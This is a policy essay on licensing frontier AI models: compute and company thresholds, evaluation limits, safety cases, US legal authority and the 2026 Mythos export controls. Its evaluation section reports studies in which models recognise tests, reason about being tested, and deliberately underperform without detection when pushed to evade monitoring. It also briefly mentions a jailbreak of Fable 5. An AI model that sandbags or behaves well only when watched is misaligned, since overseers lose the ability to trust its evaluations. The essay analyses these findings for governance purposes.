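A threshold on training compute also doesn't count the computation a model uses when it answers a question. This mattered little until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On many tasks o1 does better the longer it works, and other leading developers soon copied the approach. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's threshold (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

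A developer might therefore train a model below the threshold and use heavy computation at run time to match the models above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole approach, but notes that a model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times the usual run-time computation, might be unable to use most of it. Researchers would first have to find ways for models to use the extra computation.

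Adding run-time computation to the threshold would create a different problem, because the total depends on how each customer uses the model. The same model might need a license when a laboratory ran it for a week on one problem but not when a student asked it a single short question. The agency would then be licensing uses, which the developer may not be able to predict. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that adding a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 might make the approach workable, though more models would then need a license.

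Even total training compute has become harder to define. A few months before o1 appeared, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later refinement usually added about 1 percent to the computation. They also thought refinement was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that refinement took 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many observers expected that share to grow. Counting only the main run would therefore leave out more and more of what makes a model capable.

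Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a statute would have to answer. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts toward the threshold. A model that keeps learning after release might never have a final total. A developer might also use a licensed model to find a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might need a license in one state but not in a neighboring one.

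Developers can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as a way to get comparable abilities with far less computation, possibly below any threshold. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act partly anticipates this by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends ways to close several such gaps, arguing that nothing else identifies potentially dangerous models as easily as compute thresholds do. Companies will still design products to fit the rules. Guha and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which responded to American export controls by making chips for China that ran just slowly enough to be legal.

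### How many models would qualify

Guha and colleagues also worry that too many models will qualify. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 when they wrote, and they feared that even a small proportion of these could overwhelm a government registry. They were discussing registration, but the number of models would be a greater burden under licensing, because each application needs a full review.

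Kumar and Manning (2025) provide a way to test this in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the computation devoted to AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would train models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with the 90 percent range for 2028. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's releases.

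| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, or larger | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the medians imply that an agency would face about 34 new models in 2028, or one every 11 days. Guha and colleagues' fear of an unmanageable number of models therefore does not fit a high compute threshold. The work could still overwhelm a small agency if each model needs its own negotiated list of requirements and a board of experts, as under *Certified Safe*.

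The forecast could be too high or too low. It includes models that developers might offer only in China, where American law would not require a license. It leaves out models that companies keep for internal use, which would need a development license, and versions that other companies modify. The database behind it covers only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges. But they had taken their assumptions from the same period, so this is weaker support than a test on other years would be.

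The table also shows why algorithmic progress makes the threshold hard to set. If the agency lowers it to 10^25 to catch smaller models with the same abilities, the forecast for 2028 roughly doubles, to 165 models. If the agency raises it to 10^27, the forecast falls to 27, but many models at least as capable as those that first caused concern would no longer need a license.

California's legislators tried to limit how many models SB 1047 covered by amending it to include only those whose computation also cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP, and that amount would double every 2.1 years if prices kept halving at that rate. A cost test therefore raises the computation threshold automatically while better algorithms are reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs.

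Another option is a threshold that moves with the field. Hooker recommends covering a top percentile of each year's models, judged by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Kumar and Manning tested a simpler version that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The number of models covered each year stays almost constant (last row of the table), which would help an agency plan its staffing. But if the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, in about a year and a half a new model could match today's largest without needing a license. It would be as dangerous as today's model, unless society had learned to defend itself in the meantime.

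### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these criticisms and propose using compute only to select models for closer scrutiny. They argue that cruder measures should trigger milder duties. Crossing the threshold would oblige a developer to notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly uses a contaminant's concentration to decide whether a site needs a full risk assessment. In their view, Hooker's critique lacks nuance about this limited function.

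The EU's AI Act comes close to this design. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk," but the developer can try to show that its model does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk, based on criteria such as the number of users.

A filter of this kind handles false alarms better than misses. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it gets no official attention unless somebody already suspects it, and by then it may be on the market. Hooker's examples of capable small models therefore remain a problem even if compute is used only as a filter.

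Licensing would also make the compute threshold trigger a heavier requirement than Heim and Koessler had in mind. Officials would have to decide on a development license before they had any test results. Heim and Koessler do leave some room for this. They would allow precautionary measures, such as strong security, based on compute alone, provided that the developer could drop them if the model proved harmless.

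### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold would apply to any model with a specified dangerous ability, however its developer trained it. In principle, this fits the purpose of licensing most closely, since it would cover a small model that could hack as well as Larch and exempt a huge one that could do nothing harmful.

An ability is hard to define in a way that officials can measure. Guha and colleagues found no agreed method for quantifying something like catastrophic risk. One bill they cite, drafted by the Center for AI Policy, included among its criteria a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admissions test. An SAT score is easy to measure but is weak evidence of a model's ability to hack or to design biological weapons. The criterion could cover a good tutoring program and miss a specialized model that designed pathogens.

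Better tests can also fail. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data, or badly because its developer trained it to fail. Heim and Koessler add that evaluators can rarely prove that an ability is absent, and that a model might deliberately underperform. A model can also score below the threshold when tested and rise above it months later, after someone fine-tunes it, finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software.

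Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has reason not to look for one. An agency could do the testing itself, but it would first need a way to choose which models to test, and compute is the obvious candidate. A capability threshold for a development license would also have to rely on forecasts like those in Larch's application, because the license would be required before the model could be tested.

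The US government adopted a version of this approach in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models, required agencies to create a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models." The order gave agencies 60 days to define that term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage.

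Such a benchmark would probably catch Larch. It would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It could also catch tools built for defense, because finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to it, but also prevents outside researchers from checking how good it is. Developers can live with not knowing whether their model is covered if the scheme is voluntary, but under a licensing law they could break the law without knowing it, unless the agency had to tell them in advance.

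### Thresholds based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of trying to identify dangerous models one by one. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They take no position on what covered companies should have to do, but the possibilities they mention range from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A license requirement could therefore use the same spending threshold.

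They argue that many dangers come from the company's conduct rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would need a license on its own. A company-level rule can cover all of these cases. It also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. Covered companies could, for instance, report regularly on any dangerous abilities they had found in anything they were training or running.

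Licensing companies rather than individual models would mean few applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, while Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based trigger to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

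But a $1 billion trigger could exempt a company training a very large model. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the usual threshold, would cost about $700 million. A company could train such a model without a license as long as its other research that year cost less than $300 million. The rule would also miss a small company that reached similar abilities through distillation. But it would cover a large company that divided its billion among many modest models. It would also cover harmless products from every company above the trigger.

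A company might also split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such maneuvers. Banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. Attempts would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Combining the two kinds of trigger would close some of these gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, covering any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and then regulating the company's activities as a whole. This would cover the $700 million run but bring back the problems of counting compute. A law could instead require both a large model and high spending, which would exempt more small developers but also miss more of the dangerous models.

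No version solves the problem that most concerns Ball and Ramakrishnan. If models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, the companies that matter will no longer be the ones that spend the most. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. Strict controls on using or even possessing such models might seem necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who trained the model.

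## Whether safety can be certified before release

Once a law has made clear that Larch needs a license, officials still have to decide whether Larch is safe enough to release. Some critics doubt that anyone could base that decision on good evidence, however capable the agency's staff. Their objection amounts to a short argument:

1. A license certifies that a model meets the agency's safety requirements.
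2. An agency can know that a model meets a requirement only if some test shows it.
3. For general-purpose models, such tests do not exist, or they cannot cover the ways people will use the model.
4. A license therefore certifies something that nobody has verified.

Guha and colleagues supply much of the reasoning behind the claim that adequate tests are missing. If that claim is right, a license could be worse than no license, because people would trust a certified model more than the evidence justified. Supporters of licensing concede part of the claim. *Certified Safe* calls both writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them "deep" challenges, and it accepts that certification "will lose its bite" if nobody can develop reliable methods.

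### What a certification basis has to achieve

In aviation, the certification basis works because the FAA can check each requirement against experimental results that show whether an airplane satisfies it. *Certified Safe* proposes the same approach for AI models. Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that a test exists, or soon will, that reliably distinguishes models that meet it from those that do not. Each should also be specific, with numbers wherever possible. For a public model, one requirement might cap the rate of biased answers on a standard set of questions. Finally, the list should be comprehensive enough that meeting every requirement justifies confidence in the release.

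The rule that an airplane's emergency lights must last ten minutes is easy to check. Engineers recreate the worst conditions in which the lights might have to work, switch the lights on and time them. The lights behave the same way whether or not an inspector is present, and later airplanes of the same design carry the same lights.

A comparable rule for a frontier model might be that it must give an amateur no meaningful help toward making a biological weapon. A tester would have to decide how much the amateur already knows, how long they may keep trying and how much help is "meaningful." The result can also depend on what the tester compares the model with. In a widely reported 2023 MIT study, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour to gather information relevant to causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia produced substantially similar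 pointers. Those chatbots might therefore have broken the rule when compared with having no information at all, but satisfied it when compared with an encyclopedia.

An agency could make the rule easier to test by requiring, for example, that the model refuse 99.9 percent of 5,000 prepared questions. A model could meet that specific, demonstrable requirement and still help someone who asked a question outside the set. *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can create "an illusion of safety assurance" and suggests that early lists should lean toward general principles, which cover more dangers but are harder to test. The FAA has largely avoided this trade-off by accumulating thousands of detailed conditions for transport airplanes over decades of experience.

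Aviation regulators can also quantify risk. For a commercial space launch, the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast may not exceed 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. A developer might try to produce a similar figure by counting failures. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get hacking help from Larch and it refuses every time. The developer can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in every 10,000 similar attempts would succeed. If customers made a million such attempts a year, as many as 300 could still work. The estimate also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble the customers', but a determined attacker will keep looking for an approach that the testers missed.

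*Certified Safe* finds no reliable way to estimate the probability of most AI risks. Drug regulators can draw on a century of recorded harms, but there is no comparable record for frontier AI. The paper suggests that regulators may not need exact figures. For instance, if risk is already below a clearly unacceptable level, they could require developers to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Somebody would still have to judge whether Larch was below that level.

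Completeness is the hardest of the three properties to achieve. The usual method is to list the ways a system could cause harm and write a requirement for each. For example, airplane designers imagined that both pilots might collapse, so the rules require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. With a technology only a few years old, the list will probably omit harms that nobody has thought of. Regulators may also assume that future harms won't be much worse than the worst so far, an error known as the Lucretius problem. The list can also miss dangers that come from combining abilities. Larch might pass one test of how well it finds software flaws and another of how long it can work unattended, yet be dangerous to release because a customer could use both abilities together.

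### Models built for no particular task

Safety tests work best when they imitate real use. Guha and colleagues point out that carmakers' crash tests reproduce the kinds of collision common on real roads. Even these tests can mislead. Testers have relied on dummies with male anatomy, which could help explain why men and women fare differently in real crashes. Developers of a frontier model have a much harder job because they don't know many of its uses when they build it. Researchers call such models "taskless," and Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator can set a standard for a product with no specific application.

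*Certified Safe* proposes licensing a model only for a particular kind of deployment. This offers limited help, because even if a certificate restricted Larch to a website and a programming interface, people could still ask it almost anything through the website.

Narrowing the list of dangers is more promising. An agency that asks only whether Larch could help an amateur attack a company's network does not need to foresee everything else customers might do with it. The answer may be fairly easy to find for a weak model. If skilled testers with plenty of time cannot get it through the early steps of an attack, it is unlikely to help an amateur complete one. A stronger model may clearly have the ability, and the developer then has to show that safeguards will keep customers from using that ability. This is much harder to test, because it depends on how the model and its safeguards will respond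 to people who are trying to defeat them.

Standards are also contested. Fairness, for example, has several technical definitions that can conflict, so a model that passes under one may fail under another. Guha and colleagues argue that such conflicts become more visible as a proposed rule becomes more concrete. This is a serious problem for a license that covers bias, privacy and accuracy together, but less so for one that covers only mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks, because people mostly agree on what to prevent. They may still disagree about how much risk to accept.

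### How reliable the tests were in 2025 and 2026

The broadest review of the evidence supports much of the objection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. They wrote that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviors. In one study they cite, language models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks.

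Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The tests gave developers reason to be more cautious, which is useful to a regulator, but they could not establish that the models were harmless, which the rule about weapons would require.

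Results also depend on the test format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. If the pass mark for a license were 90 percent, a model that passed with 95 in one format might fail with as little as 75 in another. The paper recommends testing models in the full range of setups in which developers and their customers intend to use them, including inside the software that lets a model act as an agent. An agency could require this, which would make testing more expensive but the results more relevant.

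A model's ability to recognize a test is a harder problem, because adding similar tests does not solve it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks rest on the assumption that a model's behavior under test predicts its behavior in deployment. A model that can tell testing from deployment might behave well only during tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which kind each one was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest release did best. Because the models were answering a direct question about a finished transcript, the results show that they can make this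 distinction, but not how often they make it unprompted or whether it changes their behavior.

The evidence that suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and the model's safety-relevant behavior changed. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent when it did not. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. Suspicion may have made the models more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both looked like tests and called for more care. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned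 that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, then did what the operator had asked.

The problem has already affected the assessment of a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026 with largely encouraging results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added to its discussion of limitations that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, found that Astra so often showed awareness of being tested that low rates of misbehavior in Apollo's tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment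 or misalignment."

A licensing board with the same results would have had little basis for certifying that Astra would behave well, but a much better one for treating it as dangerous. OpenAI concluded from its tests that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, especially since OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Evaluations can therefore give an agency strong grounds for refusing a license or demanding safeguards, but much weaker grounds for granting a license.

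### When an updated model needs a new license

Even a perfect test would apply only to the version the agency examined. Developers often update their models to fix errors and keep up with changing conditions, and an update can alter a model's behavior or open it to new kinds of misuse. Guha and colleagues argue that this matters more for licensing than for disclosure or registration, because under licensing the developer may have to wait. If every update needs a new license, customers keep using a model with a known flaw while officials review the fix. Exempting updates would avoid that delay, but the licensed version may soon be one that nobody uses anymore.

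The question can arise quickly. Within four weeks of publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added appendices on two related models, Sol and Luna, and on "dots," always-on agents powered by Astra. A licensing rule that covered only changes to the model might have allowed dots to be released without review. *Certified Safe* ties permission to a specified kind of deployment, so its proposal would probably have required a new approval. For smaller changes after release, *Certified Safe* would have the agency repeat a sample of the tests, with the sample size depending on how significant the change was, but it does not define what makes a change significant.

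The FDA has faced the same difficulty with medical software. It had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, the first in 1995, so licensing can work for AI with a narrow purpose. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) that the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application, which lets the agency approve future changes in advance. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

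According to a legal alert on the guidance by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and the manufacturer must carry them out exactly as the plan specifies. If a change is not in the plan, or cannot meet the plan's criteria, the manufacturer needs a new submission. For example, the maker of a program that finds veins might get advance permission to retrain it on more images, as long as it stayed at least 98 percent accurate on an agreed test, but might need new approval to use it on a different group of patients. Guha and colleagues found that the FDA's draft of the policy covered limited updates over time but not changes of setting or patient population.

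Such plans could handle some updates to frontier models. Larch's developer might get advance permission for repairs that make the model refuse newly discovered kinds of attack, provided that the developer repeated the hacking tests after each repair and the results got no worse. The plan would do less for an update that gave Larch new abilities or let it work unattended for days, because the developer may be unable to specify such changes in advance. A change control plan can reduce the delay and paperwork of relicensing, but it still depends on tests that can reliably show whether the updated model is acceptable.

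Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timelines suit frontier models. They cite research showing that the median review time for new drugs fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. The researchers thought the faster reviews might have relied on less evidence. In 2024, *Certified Safe* estimated that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. A ten-month review would take up much of the time before a model's successor arrived.

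### Licensing security and conduct

Supporters of licensing can respond by changing what a license certifies. Officials could check whether a data center is secure against intruders, whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and whether someone has the authority to stop a training run. These are facts about buildings and organizations, so inspectors can verify them without predicting how a model will behave. A development license would rest largely on such checks anyway.

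This answers the objection well for theft, because experts can test a developer's defenses by attacking them, and strong defenses protect a dangerous model even if nobody has measured exactly how dangerous it is. Officials still need some estimate of the model's abilities to decide how much security to require, but they can allow for error by requiring more security than they think necessary.

The answer is weaker for misuse and loss of control. A developer could follow every required procedure and still release a harmful model. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world, partly because few companies report incidents. A license based on conduct would therefore show only that the developer had taken specified precautions, not that the model was safe or even that the precautions had made it much safer. Such a license would still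 be useful, since a company that skips its tests or ignores the results is probably more dangerous than one that does neither. But the agency granting it would have to avoid describing it as a certificate of safety.

### Requiring a safety case

The special condition on hacking already required Larch's developer to build a structured argument, because no single test could show that the condition was met. Engineers call such an argument a safety case when it aims to show that a system is safe enough for a given use. Bengio and colleagues note that some AI developers' safety frameworks refer to safety cases.

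Larch's developer might claim that releasing Larch will not substantially help amateurs break into company networks. It could divide this claim into separate claims about ordinary customers, customers who try to get around the safeguards, and thieves who steal the model. The argument about customers could combine test results with evidence about monitoring and identity checks. The argument about thieves could rest mainly on the security of the data center. This flexibility weakens the objection's assumption that every requirement needs its own test.

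A safety case also makes its assumptions explicit. If the developer relies on Larch's good behavior in tests, the argument needs a separate claim that Larch behaves the same way in ordinary use, and reviewers can ask for evidence for that claim. After Apollo's verdict on Astra, they would have good reason to reject it if the only evidence were more tests that Larch could recognize as tests.

However, the structure of a safety argument cannot make weak evidence strong. *Certified Safe* describes a proposal to assign a probability to every claim and combine them into a probability for the whole argument. In its example, the regulator and the developer might judge one claim 99.7 percent likely to be true. If an argument needed 100 such claims, all independent, the chance that all were true would be only about 74 percent.

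Layers of protection can make a successful attack less likely. If Larch's refusals fail against one attack in 100 and its monitoring misses one in 100, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, as long as the failures are independent. But a method that defeats one layer may also defeat the other, in which case the second adds much less protection. Calculating the benefit therefore requires evidence about how the failures are related.

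A safety case answers the objection only where officials can check the evidence for its most important claims, such as that security is strong or that a weak model cannot do serious damage. In other cases, a license would mean that expert reviewers had found the developer's argument convincing. Their approval might be the best judgment available, but it would not verify that the model is safe.

### Provisional and staged licenses

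An agency could also grant permission in steps. Bengio and colleagues list releasing a model to limited groups of users as one way developers can keep more options open if it causes unexpected harm. Larch might go first to 1,000 vetted security companies, under close monitoring, and reach the public three months later if nothing serious had gone wrong.

This approach addresses the gap between tests and real use by producing evidence about real use. It would be good at revealing common problems, such as bad advice or a safeguard that customers often get around by accident, but much less informative about rare ones. If none of the 1,000 companies caused a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 incidents among a million public customers. Even this estimate could be too low, because vetted companies are less likely than the public to include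 people who want to attack someone.

Staging works only if officials can reverse a step or stop before the next one. They can withdraw access to a model that runs on its developer's computers, although this will hurt customers who depend on it. But they cannot retrieve stolen copies or undo a catastrophe that happens during the trial. A provisional license therefore means only that a model is safe enough for a limited trial. That is easier to support than full certification, but the agency still needs some evidence before the trial that the worst outcomes are unlikely.

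### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Some supporters of licensing could argue that the agency should refuse a license if the developer cannot show that its model is safe. They would then treat the lack of good tests as a reason to keep models off the market rather than to give up on licensing.

Placing the burden of proof on developers prevents an agency from certifying unverified claims only if the agency is willing to refuse licenses. An agency that demanded robust, quantifiable assurances in 2026 would have had to reject every frontier model, since Bengio and colleagues found that nobody could provide them. Licensing would then have become a moratorium. Some people would welcome that, but they would need to defend it as one, including the loss of medical, scientific and commercial uses. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does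 not improve the evidence, so an agency that wanted to approve some models would have to accept weaker assurances, and it would again be unclear what its approval meant.

Licensing may lead to better safety tests over time. *Certified Safe* argues that companies would invest in better tests if their permission to sell depended on them. Drug regulation offers some support, since Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, long before modern clinical trials were standard. But the comparison is limited, because a suitable test already existed for the sulfanilamide medicine that prompted the law. The American Medical Association's laboratory found the poison when it examined the medicine, but the manufacturer had not been required to test for it. A law can require Larch's developer to run every test available in 2026, but researchers still have to invent tests that work for some of the most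 important questions about Larch's behavior.

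## The legal basis for licensing and the US government's informal approvals in 2026

Even with tests that everyone trusted, an American agency could refuse Larch a license only if Congress had given it that power and the courts upheld the law. Congress has not passed such a law, but in June 2026 the federal government imposed controls that led one company to withdraw its newest models, and it persuaded another to hold back a release. Critics called this licensing without a statute.

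### Constitutional and administrative limits

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the grounds on which a developer might sue over a regime that required approval to train a model, publish its weights (the trained parameters) or offer access through a programming interface. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models and want them to hold up in court. They expect the regime to survive such lawsuits if Congress drafts it carefully.

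A developer could challenge a licensing requirement under the First Amendment. Courts are suspicious of any rule that makes a speaker get official permission first, so the challenge would depend largely on whether a model counts as speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, from the 1990s. Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and federal law required a license to export it, as it did for weapons. He argued that he could not teach his algorithm, present it at conferences or publish it without the government's permission. A district court agreed that the program was speech. As Mark and Scher read the decision on appeal, the higher court declined to protect object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, because it instructs a machine and communicates nothing to people. The decision is not binding, and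 the Supreme Court never settled the matter.

Later courts have looked at how functional the software is. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They think it also protects text that people use a model to write, but not the model itself as a speaker. So even if Larch's developer could not show that Larch is speech, it might still argue that keeping Larch off the market burdens customers who would write with it.

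A licensing law could survive even if a court accepted that argument. Mark and Scher call a government ban on publishing particular research a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They expect courts to treat model licensing more leniently, as an administrative prior restraint, because a regular procedure would protect applicants.

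Those protections could change the design of the license. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that the film lacks constitutional protection. The Court has since relaxed parts of this rule for some business licenses. If a court applied the full rule to AI, it would conflict with the procedure in *Certified Safe*, which requires the developer to prove its case and gives the board no deadline. The emergency power proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would fit the rule much better, since officials must go to court to extend it. Treating models as speech would therefore make it harder to keep the burden of proof on the developer.

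Mark and Scher regard administrative law as the largest obstacle. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and under the major questions doctrine, courts demand clear authorization before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Control over the release of the most advanced AI models would very likely qualify, so an agency could not safely rely on a vague phrase in an older statute. After Congress acted, the agency would normally have to publish each proposed rule, consider public comments and defend the final version in court. Mark and Scher worry that AI changes too fast for this process. Congress could save time by writing the details into the statute, but the 10^26 FLOP threshold shows how quickly they can go out of date.

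Mark and Scher are less worried about due process. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without fair procedures, and a license can count as property once someone holds it. They advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. If Larch's permission to train were an entitlement, its developer could demand the reasons for the six-week pause and a chance to respond. A statute could reduce this risk by stating that the permission depends on the model staying within its predicted range.

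### What existing powers allow

Without a new statute, officials would have to build a licensing regime from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, surveyed these laws in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* and concluded that they could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the creation and release of frontier models. It found five sources of power that looked particularly promising for parts of such a system: the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's authority to protect consumers.

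The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president influence private industry for national defense. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on it. LawAI considered the public arguments against that use legally dubious, but noted that the government had mostly used the power for one-time industry surveys and had rarely, if ever, required reports indefinitely. Another part of the Act lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. In theory, the government could use it to reserve advanced chips for developers that met its safety requirements, which would be a partial licensing regime. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used a related power to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict production. When LawAI wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025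 unless Congress renewed it.

Export controls are closer to what a licensing agency would need, because they already work through licenses. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need its permission to export, either to any country or to certain ones. The regulations define "export" to include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. In some circumstances the department can also impose restrictions by writing to a single company. LawAI thought the government was likely to use these controls in new ways for frontier AI soon.

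The controls have two limits as a safety regime. They generally do not apply to software published without restrictions, so they are a poor tool against open-weight models. They also regulate who receives a technology, so an American company that could limit itself to American customers would not need an export license, however dangerous its model was.

### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In early April 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, unveiled Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Until then, according to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), developers could train, test and freely deploy their models. At first, Anthropic itself chose which organizations could use Mythos, through a program called Project Glasswing.

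President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could ask the government whether a model's hacking ability, as measured by a classified test, made it a "covered frontier model." They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and work with officials to choose those partners. The order set no waiting period before public release.

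The order also included a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only how that section can be read. A later section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the Commerce Department's authority to require export licenses.

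Ten days later, on June 12, the department used that authority, writing to Anthropic to impose export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version that Anthropic had released to the public. According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States," including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could in theory have continued to use the models. But Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, because it could not quickly separate American users of a widely distributed product from foreign ones, and because some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals.

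The government's reasons remain disputed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that officials acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. Froman lists two other explanations that were circulating at the time. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other was that the controls continued a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

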